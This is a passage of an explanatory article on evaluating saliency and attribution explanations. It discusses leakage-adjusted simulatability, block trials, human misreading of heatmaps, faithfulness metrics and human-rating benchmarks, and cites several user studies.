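The raw gain is 30 points, because the leaking items make up four fifths of the total. LAS weights both groups equally, so it is (40 − 10)/2 = 15 points.

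But LAS only limits the effect of leakage. In the example, it is still clearly positive, even though the explanation made predictions worse wherever it didn't give away the output. A study should therefore also report the separate gains for leaking and non-leaking items, which show this. LAS can also be noisy if one group is small. Here, a change in one non-leaking item would move LAS by 2.5 points but the raw gain by only one point.

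The grouping is approximate too. If there are four possible outputs, an observer who learns nothing from the explanation will still guess right a quarter of the time, and those items will count as leaking. The non-leaking group includes every item where the explanation alone pointed to the wrong output, so we should expect low gains there. Three of the researchers acted as the observer on 600 items. They agreed with T5 about leakage in 78% of cases, but they could infer the output from the explanation alone for 87 of the 214 items that T5 had classed as non-leaking.

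Even so, the adjustment can change which explanations look best. These are some of the results on multiple-choice questions about common sense:

| Explanations | Observer's accuracy | LAS |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 90.1% | 14.7 |
| Written by the model for the answer it chose | 92.3% | −1.3 |
| Written by a model for every option, before another model chose | 88.5% | 10.3 |

Explanations written for the chosen answer gave the highest accuracy, but their LAS was not clearly different from zero (the interval is plus or minus 4 points). In another task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the observer was right 93.7% of the time with one type of explanation, but the LAS of that type was −15.8.

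### When naming the block is the task

Hase and colleagues don't think leakage makes an explanation bad. A good reason for an answer often makes the answer obvious. Explanations written by people leaked about 85% of the time on the common-sense questions and 97% on the sentence task, as estimated using T5.

Leakage is even less of a fault in a block trial, because the reader predicts the source of the answer rather than the answer itself. An attribution with nearly all its weight on the plaque reveals the correct response, as it should. If an experimenter applied LAS to the choice of block, nearly every clear and accurate attribution would count as leaking, and the few unclear or wrong ones would make up half of the score.

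An attribution would still be faulty if it marked the plaque for a reason unrelated to the model, for example because the method highlights anything that looks like a date. An experimenter could detect this by running the same four items through two models, one that takes the year from the plaque and one that takes it from the first paragraph. A method that just highlights dates would produce the same display for both. Readers who relied on that display, or only on their own knowledge, could not tell the two trials apart, so on average they would be right at most half the time.

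Accuracy in a block trial still depends on both the method and the reader. Let h be the share of trials in which the correct block has the highest total score, and r the share in which readers correctly identify the block with the highest total. If there are four blocks, and misreadings are independent of the method's errors and spread evenly over the other three blocks, then:

accuracy = h × r + (1 − h) × (1 − r)/3

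The last term covers readers who misread a wrong attribution and happen to name the right block. An accuracy of 60% could mean that the method is right 60% of the time and readers never misread it, or that the method is always right and readers misread it 40% of the time. The method and the readers could also each be right about 76% of the time. A better method would help in the first case, and a better display in the second. Tests against a known source measure h, so an experimenter who runs both kinds of test can calculate r.

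### Low accuracy from a good explanation

If readers already predict the model's decisions with 90% accuracy without an explanation, even a perfect explanation can add only 10 percentage points. A small gain may therefore just mean that the task was easy.

People may also misread an accurate explanation. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues, 2022) showed 50 crowd workers 150 short sentences from reviews, with the words shaded in red. The workers rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, from 1 to 7. The shading was random, so it had nothing to do with the words' meaning or length.

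The strength of the colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, so people mostly read the display as intended. But other things mattered too:

- Longer words got higher ratings, up to about eight letters, after which the ratings fell again.
- Words in long sentences got lower ratings.
- Strongly positive or negative words got higher ratings.
- Ratings rose over the course of the session.

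One participant gave a full stop only a 3, although it was shaded red, because they didn't see why it would be important.

The effect of word length appeared again in a German version with 25 people, and in a study with 60 people that used real attributions instead of random ones. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) reproduced it with Shapley-based scores on Wikipedia texts. When Schuff and colleagues replaced the shading with bars, which take up the same space for every word, the effect disappeared, but most of the other distortions remained.

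These studies used only text and asked about single words, so they don't show how large such errors would be for whole blocks. People might overestimate the importance of a long paragraph or a big photograph simply because its coloured area is larger. They may also discount whatever they find implausible, as with the full stop. If so, they will misread an attribution most often when the model used something unexpected, which is when they need the attribution most.

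Even an explanation designed to reveal the right response may not help much. Im and colleagues tested people with machine learning experience on two tasks. In one, they mostly chose which of two models was more likely to classify a picture correctly. In the other, they predicted whether blurring part of a picture would change a model's output. Some of them saw "oracle" heatmaps, which followed simple rules to show the same pattern for most pictures with the same right response.

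The oracle heatmaps raised accuracy from 67.8% to 75.6% on the first task and from 56.9% to 68.1% on the second, but neither difference was significant. The percentages are consistent with only six people per condition, so the study can't rule out a gain of 20 points on either task. The more informative result is that people interpreted the oracle heatmaps in very different ways, so an explanation can contain the answer and still leave readers unsure what it means.

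Average accuracy across several explanation methods can also be near chance when one of them works. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 people looked at heatmaps and judged which of two concepts had mattered more to a model. They were right 52% of the time, where chance was 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right. But whenever one of the two heatmap methods conveyed the right concept, the other conveyed the wrong one, which would make an average near 50% almost inevitable, however well people read the heatmaps.

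Finally, people may learn something from an explanation that a prediction test doesn't measure. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) found that heatmaps helped people notice some features the model responds to, but gave them very limited help in predicting its outputs for new images.

### Do faithfulness metrics predict how much people are helped?

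If automatic faithfulness scores predicted how much an explanation helps people, researchers could skip the human experiments. Colin and colleagues tested this with 1,150 participants and three pairs of classes:

- **Huskies and wolves.** The model had learned to use the background, and people had to discover this bias.
- **Leaves from two plant families.** Lay people can't normally tell them apart, so they had to learn the model's strategy.
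- **Kit foxes and red foxes.** The model often confused the two, and people had to understand its mistakes.

Participants went through three rounds, each with five training images, which came with explanations, and seven test images, which didn't. The table shows average accuracy divided by that of people who trained without explanations, so 1 means no effect. Asterisks mark significant improvements:

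| Method | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| Saliency (plain gradients) | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient × input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Heatmap made without the model | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Average accuracy on huskies and wolves was 82.5% with Grad-CAM and 61.6% without explanations. On foxes, no method helped, and Grad-CAM had the lowest score of all. The same method can therefore help a lot on one task and not at all on another, so accuracy on a single task is weak evidence of the method's general quality.

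These results had little relation to the methods' deletion scores. On the two tasks where attributions helped, the least useful methods had some of the best scores. Colin and colleagues suggest that focusing too much on faithfulness may make explanations less useful.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence, which comes from six methods and two tasks. Deletion scores may also measure faithfulness poorly. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that these scores are sensitive to the size of the pieces removed, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks confidence in the predicted class or the correct one. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes Fake-CAM, a deliberately wrong attribution that can beat leading methods on existing metrics. The weak relation may therefore reflect a flaw in the metrics, and faithfulness itself may still matter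 a great deal.

A faithful attribution may also leave out what people need to predict the model's decision, because it shows where the evidence is in an image but not what the model detected there.

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared people's ratings, their performance and automatic metrics in one study. They randomly assigned 166 people to see heatmaps from one of three methods: Grad-CAM, LIME or guided backpropagation, a gradient method that mostly highlights edges. The groups didn't differ in trust or satisfaction. Grad-CAM improved people's understanding of the classifier the most, as measured by tasks such as estimating its accuracy, while guided backpropagation had the best automatic scores. Some of the automatic metrics were related to people's performance, but often in the opposite direction to the one expected.

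### What ratings and human attention measure instead

Asking people what they think of an explanation is easier than testing them on it. *Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) presents PASTA, a collection of about 633,000 ratings that 24 people gave to explanations for image classifiers. The questions include whether the explanation matches how the rater would explain the predicted class, can be trusted and is easy to understand. The raters didn't have to predict anything, so the ratings measure how plausible and readable an explanation seems, not whether people would interpret it correctly.

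Kazmierczak and colleagues also trained a model to predict the ratings, then adjusted a heatmap method to maximise only the predicted rating. For one picture, the predicted rating rose from 4.13 to 4.32, while a faithfulness score fell from 0.098 to 0.033. The heatmap highlighted irrelevant areas and left out relevant ones. For a second picture, the predicted rating rose from 2.82 to 3.15 and the faithfulness score hardly changed. Two pictures can't show how common this is, but the first shows that a heatmap can become more appealing and less faithful at the same time. Jacovi and Goldberg call the pursuit of plausibility an ethical issue in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020).

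Ratings have biases of their own. When Hase and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate explanations, the best predictor of a high rating was whether the explanation gave away the answer. LAS didn't correlate well with the ratings. Mohseni, Block and Ragan (2021) found in *Quantitative Evaluation of Machine Learning Explanations* that people rating heatmaps of cat and dog pictures tended to overlook spill into the background but marked down heatmaps that missed part of the animal. A heatmap that covers too much may therefore get good ratings, even though readers would find it harder to tell which block the model used.

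Another common test compares a heatmap with where people look. *GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) presents a method that combines attention and gradients to explain a whole written answer, with scores for both the image and the words of the prompt. The test compares only the image scores with maps of the areas that people chose to sharpen in a blurred picture to answer a question about it. GLIMPSE reached an average rank correlation of 0.250 with these maps, compared with 0.171 for the best older method.

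If an explanation method is faithful, its agreement with human attention measures whether the model and people use the same evidence. Low agreement can mean that the explanation is wrong or that the model works differently from a person. In one of Shen's examples, the model was asked what type of tennis court a picture shows, and it correctly answered "clay". People looked at the player, while GLIMPSE highlighted the orange surface and the lines. The surface seems like the better evidence. Shen warns that agreement with people doesn't guarantee faithfulness, and that the test can penalise a method for finding other valid evidence.

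Shen also ran deletion tests, and insertion tests that add the highest-scoring parts back to a blurred image. The human maps beat GLIMPSE on all six measures, although they contain no information about the model. When software restored the top 30% of patches, for example, the human maps scored 0.502 and GLIMPSE 0.424 (higher is better). So on ordinary questions, where people look is a very good guess at what the model needs. This makes such questions a poor test of explanations, because readers could probably locate much of the evidence without seeing an attribution, and the no-explanation baseline would therefore be high.

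### The case for accuracy

Despite these problems, accuracy has an advantage over ratings because it compares people's answers with what the model did. Colin and colleagues point out that liking an explanation doesn't make anyone better at predicting the model. In a block trial with a confirmed source, a persuasive but wrong attribution will lower the score of everyone who believes it.

Prediction accuracy also measures how well an explanation communicates, which faithfulness metrics leave out. A deletion score depends only on the attribution scores, so it is the same whether readers see them as bars or as shading, even if readers predict the model's decision far more accurately with bars. If attributions are meant to inform people, a measure that can't detect this difference is incomplete.

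The drawback is that accuracy then depends on the method, display, task and readers together, so we can't tell from a low score alone which of them was at fault.

A high score can be more informative if the design rules out other explanations for it. In the trials with two models and the same four items, readers can't do well on both models by using their own knowledge, or by following a heatmap that doesn't depend on the model. If they were right 85% of the time, the attributions would have to differ according to which block each model used, and readers would have to see the difference. That would be good evidence that the attributions were faithful and readable, at least at the level of whole blocks.
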